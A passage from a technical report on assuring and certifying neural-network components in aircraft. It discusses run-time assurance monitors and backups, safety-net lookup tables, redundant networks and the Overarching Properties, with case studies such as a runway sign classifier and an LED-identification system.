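| Network | Decides when to alert in ordinary operation | The rule corrects missed R1 alerts; other errors reach the pilot | Low |
| Trusted inputs | Supply distance and closing speed without using the network's data processing | The rule tests the wrong values | High |
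| Monitor | Checks whether R1's conditions hold | A missing alert goes uncorrected | High |
| Switch | Replaces the network's output with the backup's | The backup's alert never reaches the pilot | High |
| Backup | Produces the alert | The system has no safe alternative | High |

*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) makes the same division in a case study of an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. The highly automated control software gets a low design assurance level, while the monitor, the switch and a simpler set of controls get a high one. This could reduce the cost of assurance because the most complex software no longer needs the most rigorous process, but the authority still has to accept the split.

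The R1 rule consists of two comparisons, which a team can verify by ordinary DO-178C methods up to level A. It corrects the known fault. It also corrects the silence at (0.1, 1.4), as long as the trusted inputs do not cut off speeds at 1.

**Switching condition.** The monitor has to intervene before the system reaches its limit, early enough for the backup to prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish allowed states from safe ones. For example, if a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft, being 31 metres away is allowed, but it isn't safe if the wingman is closing too fast to turn away. How early the monitor must act depends on the aircraft and the backup, since a strong turn can begin later than a gentle one.

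The rule needs a further margin for sensor errors. If each of the alerter's trusted inputs can be wrong by up to 0.05, the rule should act when the measured x1 is at most 0.35 and the measured x2 is at least 0.55. In 1.25% of the square, this adds alerts that neither R1 nor the network calls for.

**Timing margin.** In the earlier example of traffic at top speed, six seconds remain at x1 = 0.3 and the pilot takes five to respond. If the monitor runs once a second, the aircraft may cross 0.3 just after one check and be at 0.25 by the next. That leaves five seconds, all of which the pilot needs to respond. To leave two seconds for the manoeuvre, the rule must act at x1 = 0.4. R1's threshold is therefore too late for this traffic, even if the monitor enforces R1 perfectly.

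**Reliability of the network.** Hobbs and colleagues stress that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the primary controller. Suppose that controller is a network that needs intervention once every 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail once in 1,000 interventions. A dangerous output then gets through about once in a million hours. Commercial aviation allows catastrophic failures no more than about once in a billion hours. To meet that limit with the same monitor and backup, the network would have to need intervention no more than about once in a million hours.

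Instead of switching to a separate backup, some designs change the primary controller's command to the closest safe one. This makes interventions smoother. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of one such method, control barrier functions, on the VISTA F-16 test jet. The results support the method but are little evidence of how often a neural network would trigger it, because the primary controller in those tests was a human pilot.

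Developers can work from ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully. According to iTeh Standards' *ASTM F3269-21*, the approach allows upgrades to such functions without recertification of the whole system. That is plausible for the safety argument, because the backup does not change. But a new network may trigger the monitor more often, so the developer would still have to measure the intervention rate. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes work on a second revision.

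The FAA's *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) assessed run-time assurance together with contingency management, which determines what an aircraft should do when something goes wrong. It calls for better ways to manage model uncertainty, new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. The project ended in September 2024, so the report is a poor guide to later work.

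### A taxiing demonstration and a flight demonstration

Collins Aerospace first demonstrated this architecture on a network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance. One uses GPS velocity, another finds the centreline in the image by detecting edges and patterns, and the third integrates acceleration from the inertial sensors. A selector uses whichever monitor has the highest confidence at the time. The vision monitor can correct drift in the GPS estimate, and the inertial monitor takes over only when the others are unavailable.

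The system then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The slow command reduces needless stops on the runway, and gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to produce more certain results. It also shortens the stopping distance, since halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. A separate check of whether the image resembles the training data (out-of-distribution detection) only helps the system return to normal speed, so the aircraft's safety does not depend on it.

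The team used badly trained networks to provoke failures. At four in the afternoon they tested a network trained only on morning images, and at noon they tested one trained only on afternoon images. Both times, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

The later flight demonstration, which Cofer presented in May 2023, used two aircraft and a neural collision avoidance function. It worked as follows:

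1. The intruder broadcasts its position over ADS-B, a radio system that many aircraft carry, and the test aircraft detects a possible conflict.
2. The neural planner and a conventional backup planner each propose an avoidance route.
3. The run-time assurance software predicts the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan.
4. It assesses whether each plan keeps the aircraft well clear of each other.
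5. A selector chooses a plan, and the aircraft's automation flies it.

The scenarios included ordinary encounters from various directions, a moving weather cell and repeated planning to extend the assessment further ahead. One scenario used a deliberately defective network, which tests the architecture better than a good network that might never need the backup. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a similar approach planned for formation flights, where a scripted controller tests the collision avoidance and geofence protections.

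In the abstract for *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer describes the aim of the flight demonstration as guaranteeing the absence of unintended behaviours. That guarantee can apply to the protected system but not to the network, which was deliberately defective. The slides omit the number of encounters, the separation distances and the rate of needless switches. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together in flight, but not how reliably they do so.

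The guarantee also depends on the intruder's predicted path, so a plan that passes the assessment can become unsafe if the intruder turns. An aircraft that does not broadcast its position is a worse problem, because both planners and the monitor depend on that data.

### The pilot as a check

A pilot can check an output against the view outside, other instruments and common sense. This works well for the sign reader in its advisory role, because the pilot can see the sign that the system reads aloud. It works poorly for the alerter's fault, because the pilot has no reason to look for traffic when there is no alert, and the system exists partly because pilots can miss traffic.

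Time is another limit. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. He did not recover in time, despite cockpit warnings and three radio calls from his instructor. Auto GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the case to introduce run-time assurance, but here the software supervised a human pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Its record is therefore good evidence for using a simple monitor and backup, but not for using a neural network as the primary controller.

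Handing control to a pilot also takes preparation. Peterson and colleagues consider a sudden switch to simpler controls reasonable if the pilots are highly trained, know how the switching works and get a clear announcement. The operator in their example plans to employ less experienced pilots once the automation has matured. By then the manual controls may no longer be a usable backup, so the operator would need another one.

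The pilot of a small drone is on the ground. In the flight tests in Ancel (2024), the safety functions ran independently of the autopilot, and either the automation or the pilot could start a contingency manoeuvre. The automatic option matters most if the radio link fails, because the pilot can no longer intervene.

### Safety nets

A safety net corrects a network's known errors with a stored table. It suits networks that compress a complete lookup table, such as those of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. Christensen and colleagues built theirs in these steps:

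1. Run the trained network on every point of the original table's grid.
2. Store the correct advice for each point where the network is wrong.
3. In operation, round the aircraft's current state to the nearest grid point.
4. If that point is among the stored exceptions, return the stored advice. Otherwise, run the network.

For the alerter, a grid in steps of 0.1 has 121 points, of which 20 are in R1's region. The network is wrong at four of them: (0.2, 1.0), (0.3, 0.8), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.3, 1.0). Four stored exceptions therefore correct R1 on the grid.

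Rounding the network's input is essential because at (0.24, 0.94) the network alone fails to alert, which violates R1. That point rounds to (0.2, 0.9), where the network correctly alerts. If the system looked for exceptions at the rounded point but ran the network on the original input, the fault would return. R1 holds between grid points here because the edges of its region lie on the grid, which would not be true of every requirement.

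Few networks qualify for this method because it needs a table with the correct answer for every grid point. Even for the alerter, R1 and R2 give a correct answer for only 56 of the 121 points, and someone would have to specify the other 65. The Boeing network had no such table, and neither does a runway detector. Where a complete table exists, the method needs no estimate of performance on unseen grid points, because there are none. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation, with an error of zero. The method works even for a poor network, though it needs more exceptions and the table must still be correct.

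| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 9, with 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
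| Training time on a workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Average time per piece of advice on its processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems easily meet the requirement to update advice once a second, although an airborne computer would be slower. The guarantee covers only the grid points. The earlier safety net for ACAS Xu covered continuous boxes of inputs, so its guarantee is stronger between those points. Rounding also makes the advice jump from one cell to the next, whereas the original systems interpolate between grid points.

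The memory savings are less impressive than they look because Christensen and colleagues compare their totals of 4.76 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 222.83 MiB for VerticalCAS with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X, a much larger system, would need. A plain table with one byte of advice for each grid point would take about 2.1 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 34.8 MiB for VerticalCAS. These tables would give the same advice as the safety nets, use less memory and require no network to be certified. The paper estimates that better encoding could shrink the VerticalCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. The VerticalCAS table could also shrink to about 17 MiB, because half a byte is enough to distinguish nine pieces of advice.

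The network might be worth using at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion states, and storing one byte per state would exceed the 512 MB of memory in a current flight management computer. They present their results as a demonstration of the method and expect a production system to be considerably larger. It is still unknown whether the network would beat a well-compressed table.

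### Would a sufficient monitor make the network unnecessary?

If a monitor can recognise every unsafe output and a trusted backup can replace it, a developer might as well use the monitor and backup without the network. Collins Aerospace questions whether a monitor and backup can be any simpler to verify than the network.

The objection is strong for the alerter. Two comparisons enforce R1, and two more would enforce R2. The network's output would then matter only in the 63% of the square that no requirement covers. The network may avoid nuisance alerts there, but the developer would have to show that this benefit is worth the extra assurance work.

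Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. In the flight demonstration, the monitor only had to predict whether a proposed route would keep the aircraft apart, while a planner also has to find a route that avoids weather and wastes little time. Hobbs and colleagues argue more generally that the safety mechanism can ignore performance goals, so it does not become harder to verify as the primary controller grows more complex.

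A backup can also be safe but useful only for a short time. An aircraft that halts whenever it is unsure of the centreline will not hit anything beside the taxiway, but it will not reach the gate. The network therefore provides the normal service, and the backup limits the harm when that service fails. This arrangement works only if interventions are rare and the backup is safe, which halting is not if the aircraft is on a runway in front of a landing aircraft.

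Neither reply provides a rule like R1 for a runway detector. To check whether a box encloses the runway, a monitor needs the runway's location, which is what the network was built to find. A monitor can reject a box that jumps across the image between frames, but not one that smoothly follows the wrong strip of concrete.

GPS and a database of runway positions can provide an independent check on the camera-based runway detector. Ignoring errors in the aircraft's attitude, a sideways position error of 10 metres at a distance of 2,000 metres shifts the runway's expected position in the image by about 0.3°. A runway 45 metres wide spans about 1.3° at that distance, so the check would catch large detector errors. The backup could be a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again. The climb does not require the camera to find the runway. But the more closely GPS can check the detector,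 the less the aircraft needs the detector to find the runway. If the detector is meant for landings without GPS, the check is unavailable during those landings, when the aircraft depends most on the camera.

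## How the evidence is assembled and judged in real cases

Coverage reports, robustness tests, proofs and monitors each deal with part of the problem. An applicant must combine them into one case, and an authority must decide whether it is strong enough. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of evidence that a static network needs, but leaves open how much is enough at each level of criticality.

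Four documented cases give some idea of the evidence developers can offer: an industrial project, two academic studies and a hypothetical system.

| Case | Level | What stood in for structural coverage | What remained unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise-level adviser from Collins Aerospace | D | Nothing, because the objective does not apply at level D | Whether the same evidence would do for a more critical function |
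| Runway sign classifier | C | Two different networks and a monitor that compares them | How often both networks are wrong together |
| Peripheral detection for aircraft lighting | A or D, depending on the lights | Nothing, which the researchers record as a gap at level A | Whether the domain, the tests and the list of unintended behaviours are complete |
| Runway alignment system (hypothetical) | A | An argument that requirements mitigate every failure condition | Whether anyone can list every failure condition |

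### Agreement on a level D adviser

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests altitudes to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins gave the FAA a white paper that described the network and its ODD, the training data and procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

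The case is little help in deciding how to replace structural coverage, since level D does not require it. The function is also unusually easy to check because, unlike with a runway detector, a conventional algorithm for the same task should be able to supply the expected result for almost any input. Cofer, one of the three people who published this account, works for Collins. The account lists the types of evidence but gives no accuracy figures, so an outsider cannot tell how demanding the FAA was.

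An applicant with an issue paper still has to produce the evidence and get the equipment approved. In November 2024, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote in *ML meets aerospace* that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied to EASA, and forecast the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. An applicant can't use that forecast as a precedent, because a usable precedent would name the product, its assurance level and the means of compliance that the authority accepted.

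### Two networks in place of coverage

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) argue that the version of the sign reader that can brake the aircraft meets level C. They examined 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. They report meeting 14 directly and four by testing the model instead of the executable code, and they justify the other five by the system's architecture. Their table gives that justification for only four: identifying requirements that do not trace upwards, tracing low-level requirements, covering those requirements with tests, and statement coverage. They found no relevant coverage metric for tests of a network's low-level requirements.

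The architecture uses two networks that different people developed. YOLOv2 runs in MATLAB and was trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. Faster R-CNN runs in Python and was trained on images from the X-Plane simulator. A monitor compares the sign type and bounding-box position from each network, and marks the output as invalid if they differ too much. On this basis, the researchers assign level D to each network and claim level C for the whole system.

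This claim depends on the networks rarely making the same mistake, but the study doesn't measure how often they do. The monitor accepts two boxes if they share at least 32% of the total area they cover, which for boxes of equal size is slightly less than half of each box. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. It limits needless interruptions but not shared errors.

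Both networks also receive images from the same forward-facing camera. If glare hides a "do not enter" sign from both, their outputs agree and the monitor detects nothing. If only one network detects the sign, the monitor invalidates the output, so the system can't use it to brake. The design therefore protects better against misread signs than against missed ones. Luettig and colleagues say that standards still need to establish whether redundancy can justify lower assurance levels for ML components, because nobody has proved that the components will remain independent.

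The study is more convincing on data. A tool links each image to the written data requirements, so a reviewer can see that only 48 of the 552 images show snow. However, the table counts each condition separately, so it doesn't show which combinations are covered. Three airports, four types of weather, four times of day and three ranges each for distance, height and sideways offset give 1,296 combinations, and the 552 images can cover at most 43% of them. All the required distances are between 10 and 16 metres, so the evidence does not support a claim about recognising signs more than 16 metres away.

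### Known gaps at level A

Luettig and colleagues attempted level A with a much simpler task. Their system, ADIMA, identifies the colour of a connected LED by measuring voltage at several currents and passing the resulting curve to a small network. The cabin-lighting version needs level D, and the emergency-lighting version needs level A. Mistaking another device for an LED could cause a fire, which they rate as catastrophic in their safety assessment.

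The classifier scored perfectly on its training and validation data, but it identified every motor and empty connection as an LED, usually with 100% confidence. ADIMA therefore first checks each curve with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error means the device is unfamiliar, and this check flagged the motors and empty connections.

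The autoencoder missed a less obvious anomaly. The temperature tests turned out to include a different type of green LED whose curve resembled that of a blue one. A wrong colour has no safety effect in this system, but the autoencoder and the classifier both rely on the same curve, so a dangerous device with an LED-like curve could go undetected by both.

One of the pass criteria is unclear. It limits false positives to 5% and false negatives to 1% when judging an LED's health, but does not define whether an aged LED counts as healthy. The autoencoder labelled 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged LEDs as new. The researchers accept both results, partly because aged LEDs still work.

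Luettig and colleagues mark the unresolved doubts, which they call defeaters, in their safety argument. They could not show that the ODD was complete, that they had considered every device someone might connect, or that they had found every source of unintended behaviour. They also had no metric for deciding when they had enough test data. Their work did not cover several EASA objectives, including the one on generalisation bounds. That objective does not apply to the cabin version, so it is a gap only for emergency lighting. A file that marks its doubts is easier to review than one that shows only successful results, because the reviewer knows where to start.

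### The Overarching Properties

Luettig and colleagues organised their argument around the Overarching Properties. The FAA started this initiative in 2016 to find a minimum set of properties that would be enough to certify a product. There are three:

- **Intent:** the written description of the intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want from the product.
- **Correctness:** the product does what that description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
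- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact.

For the alerter, intent is in doubt because R1 and R2 leave 63% of the square unspecified. The developer would have to show that nobody needs a particular output there. Correctness fails because the alerter breaks R1. Innocuity requires showing, among other things, that the alerts on 9% of the square that no requirement calls for would not distract pilots dangerously or lead them into an unsafe manoeuvre.

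Structural coverage serves much the same purpose as innocuity but relies on examining the code. The Overarching Properties allow an applicant to propose other evidence, such as the exact map of the alerter's outputs, but the applicant and the authority must first agree on what would count as proof. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the properties are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance until someone refines them for a particular use.

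### An innocuity argument for a level A system

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) attempt such a refinement in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The FAA published their report in July 2026, with a notice that it is not FAA policy. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed an input filter and a neural network. The networks estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A flight management system combines the estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

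Engineers cannot divide a network into required and unrequired parts, so Paul and colleagues base their argument on failures. They define a failure condition as any behaviour of the component that could contribute to an unacceptable impact. If the safety assessment finds every failure condition and a requirement mitigates each one, no part of the component can cause an unacceptable impact. The first two rows of the table are the core of this argument. The other rows come from the correctness argument and the stated assumptions about neighbouring equipment.

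| What has to be true | Evidence that could support it | What rests on assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The safety assessment finds every failure condition | Hazard analysis, stress testing, searches for failures | The list is complete |
| A requirement on the component or on equipment that uses its output mitigates each one | A link from each failure to a requirement, and tests of the mitigation | The requirement is strong enough and acts in time |
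| The component meets its own requirements | Tests on independent data, robustness tests and proofs, repeated for the airborne version | The data represent real operating conditions |
| The equipment that uses its output meets its requirements | Conventional verification | The argument assumes this, and a separate process verifies it |
| Image processing before the network is the same in development, testing and flight | A comparison of processed images from all three | The argument assumes this too |

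The weakest premise is that every failure condition has been found. Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove such a list complete for systems in real-world environments. Their list includes robustness failures and inputs unlike the training data, and they say it isn't exhaustive. Describing failure conditions broadly makes it easier to cover them all. For the alerter, "silent when R1 requires an alert" would have covered the known fault even before anyone found it. But the mitigation then has to work whenever the alerter is wrongly silent, as the R1 rule does.

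To catch a wrong estimate from one network, Paul and colleagues require the flight management system to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This rule doesn't trigger an announcement if two networks make the same mistake, because their estimates agree. It also doesn't specify how much estimates must differ to count as disagreeing, or how long a cycle lasts. If a cycle takes a tenth of a second, an aircraft rolling at 50 metres a second would travel 50 metres before the announcement.

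An announcement also doesn't restore steering, and the hazard assessment rates loss of steering as catastrophic, just like incorrect steering. Unless the pilot or another sensor can take over in time, the rule replaces one catastrophic failure with another. Paul and colleagues describe the use of three networks as a simple notional example, and a real design would also need a backup.

**Meeting the component's requirements.** The report's requirements call for the network to output the angle to the centreline, but they set no error limit and do not mention sideways position. The performance figures add the squared errors in position and heading, so nobody can compare them with a limit such as TaxiNet's 1.5 metres. They do show that the network is much worse at night, with a combined error of 15.7, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the daytime conditions.

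The data come from one simulated runway and only the right-wing camera, although the system also has cameras on the nose and left wing. Another requirement is that the training data include all known non-adversarial variations in the input. A developer could satisfy this and still have a network that handles those variations badly, so this requirement would need a matching one on the network's output.

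**Relying on neighbouring equipment.** The assumption about image processing deserves a direct test because the processing crops each picture and reduces it to a grid of only 8 by 16 values, using the brightest pixels in each block. A small difference between the laboratory's version of this processing and the aircraft's could change every input to the network.

The argument shows where evidence is needed, but the report does not supply it. Its open questions include how to define an abnormal input, how to estimate a network's probability of failure, and how to test whether data represent a complex operating domain. An applicant at level A would need answers to all of these.

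### Questions for a reviewer

Agogino and colleagues define evidence as an artefact together with a verifiable statement. By that definition, "neuron coverage: 100%" isn't evidence until the developer adds the threshold, the tests and the conclusion they want to draw. The table shows how the same standard applies to other items in a file, using the alerter as an example of what a weak item can leave undetected.

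| Evidence | Question to ask | Sign that it is weak | What it could hide in the alerter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the domain | Does the percentage count combinations of conditions? | One percentage, without ranges or intervals | Four tests cover every interval of each input in R1's region but leave eight of its twelve cells empty |
| Neuron coverage | Which threshold and which tests produced it? | A percentage without a threshold | Tests A and B score 100% at a threshold of 0 but 50% at 0.5 |
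| Robustness tests | Which attacks did the team run, and from how many starting points? | One attack from one starting point | The single-step attack on test A misses the failure at (0.25, 0.95) |
| Failure rate | Where did the tests come from, and are they independent? | Thousands of video frames from a few flights | Ordinary traffic may contain no close aircraft at top speed |
| Proof | Which property and which weights does it cover? | The proof is for a model from before conversion | A weight of −1.66 on h2 satisfies R1, but rounding it to −1.75 brings the fault back |
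| Monitor | Where do its inputs come from? | It uses the network's own processed inputs | One wrong distance can silence both the network and the R1 rule |
| Redundant networks | How often are they wrong together? | Only an availability figure | Two copies of the alerter agree on every wrongful silence |

To check that a proof used the same weights as the aircraft, the reviewer can compare the checksums of the two sets. If the checksums match, the weights are almost certainly identical. If they differ because the developer converted the file to another format, the developer has to repeat the proof or show that the conversion changes the output by less than the proven margin.

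For the monitor, suppose an aircraft is at x1 = 0.25 and x2 = 1, but faulty data processing reports x1 = 0.4. The repaired alerter, with a weight of −1.5 on h2, gives a score of −0.2 and does not alert. An R1 rule that reads the same value does not alert either, because 0.4 is outside R1's region. The rule would work if it took the distance from an independent source. The sign classifier's shared camera and ADIMA's shared curve have the same weakness.

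A reviewer should also notice when one piece of evidence supports many claims. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid point and storing corrections addresses at least nine EASA objectives. This is efficient, and for a small network with a complete reference table it is much stronger evidence than testing a sample. But if the table is wrong or the grid is too coarse, several of those claims could fail together. The reviewer should therefore examine the table and grid before crediting any of the objectives.

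Deciding how much evidence is enough is harder. Luettig and colleagues point to a precedent in the rules for automatic landing in poor visibility. Under one method, the applicant flies at least 46 successful approaches. If the approaches are independent, this shows with 90% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%. Under another, the applicant flies 30 approaches, records how far each one deviates, and calculates the probability of exceeding a limit. This allows claims about much rarer events, provided that the pattern in the measured deviations also holds for larger ones.

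A network may not follow such a pattern. With x1 at 0.3, the alerter's score rises from 0.1 to 0.2 as closing speed rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Extending that line gives a safe score of 0.5 at top speed, but the actual score is −0.4 because h2 switches on just above 0.7. Before accepting a similar calculation for a network, a reviewer should ask for tests or a proof that cover the limit itself.
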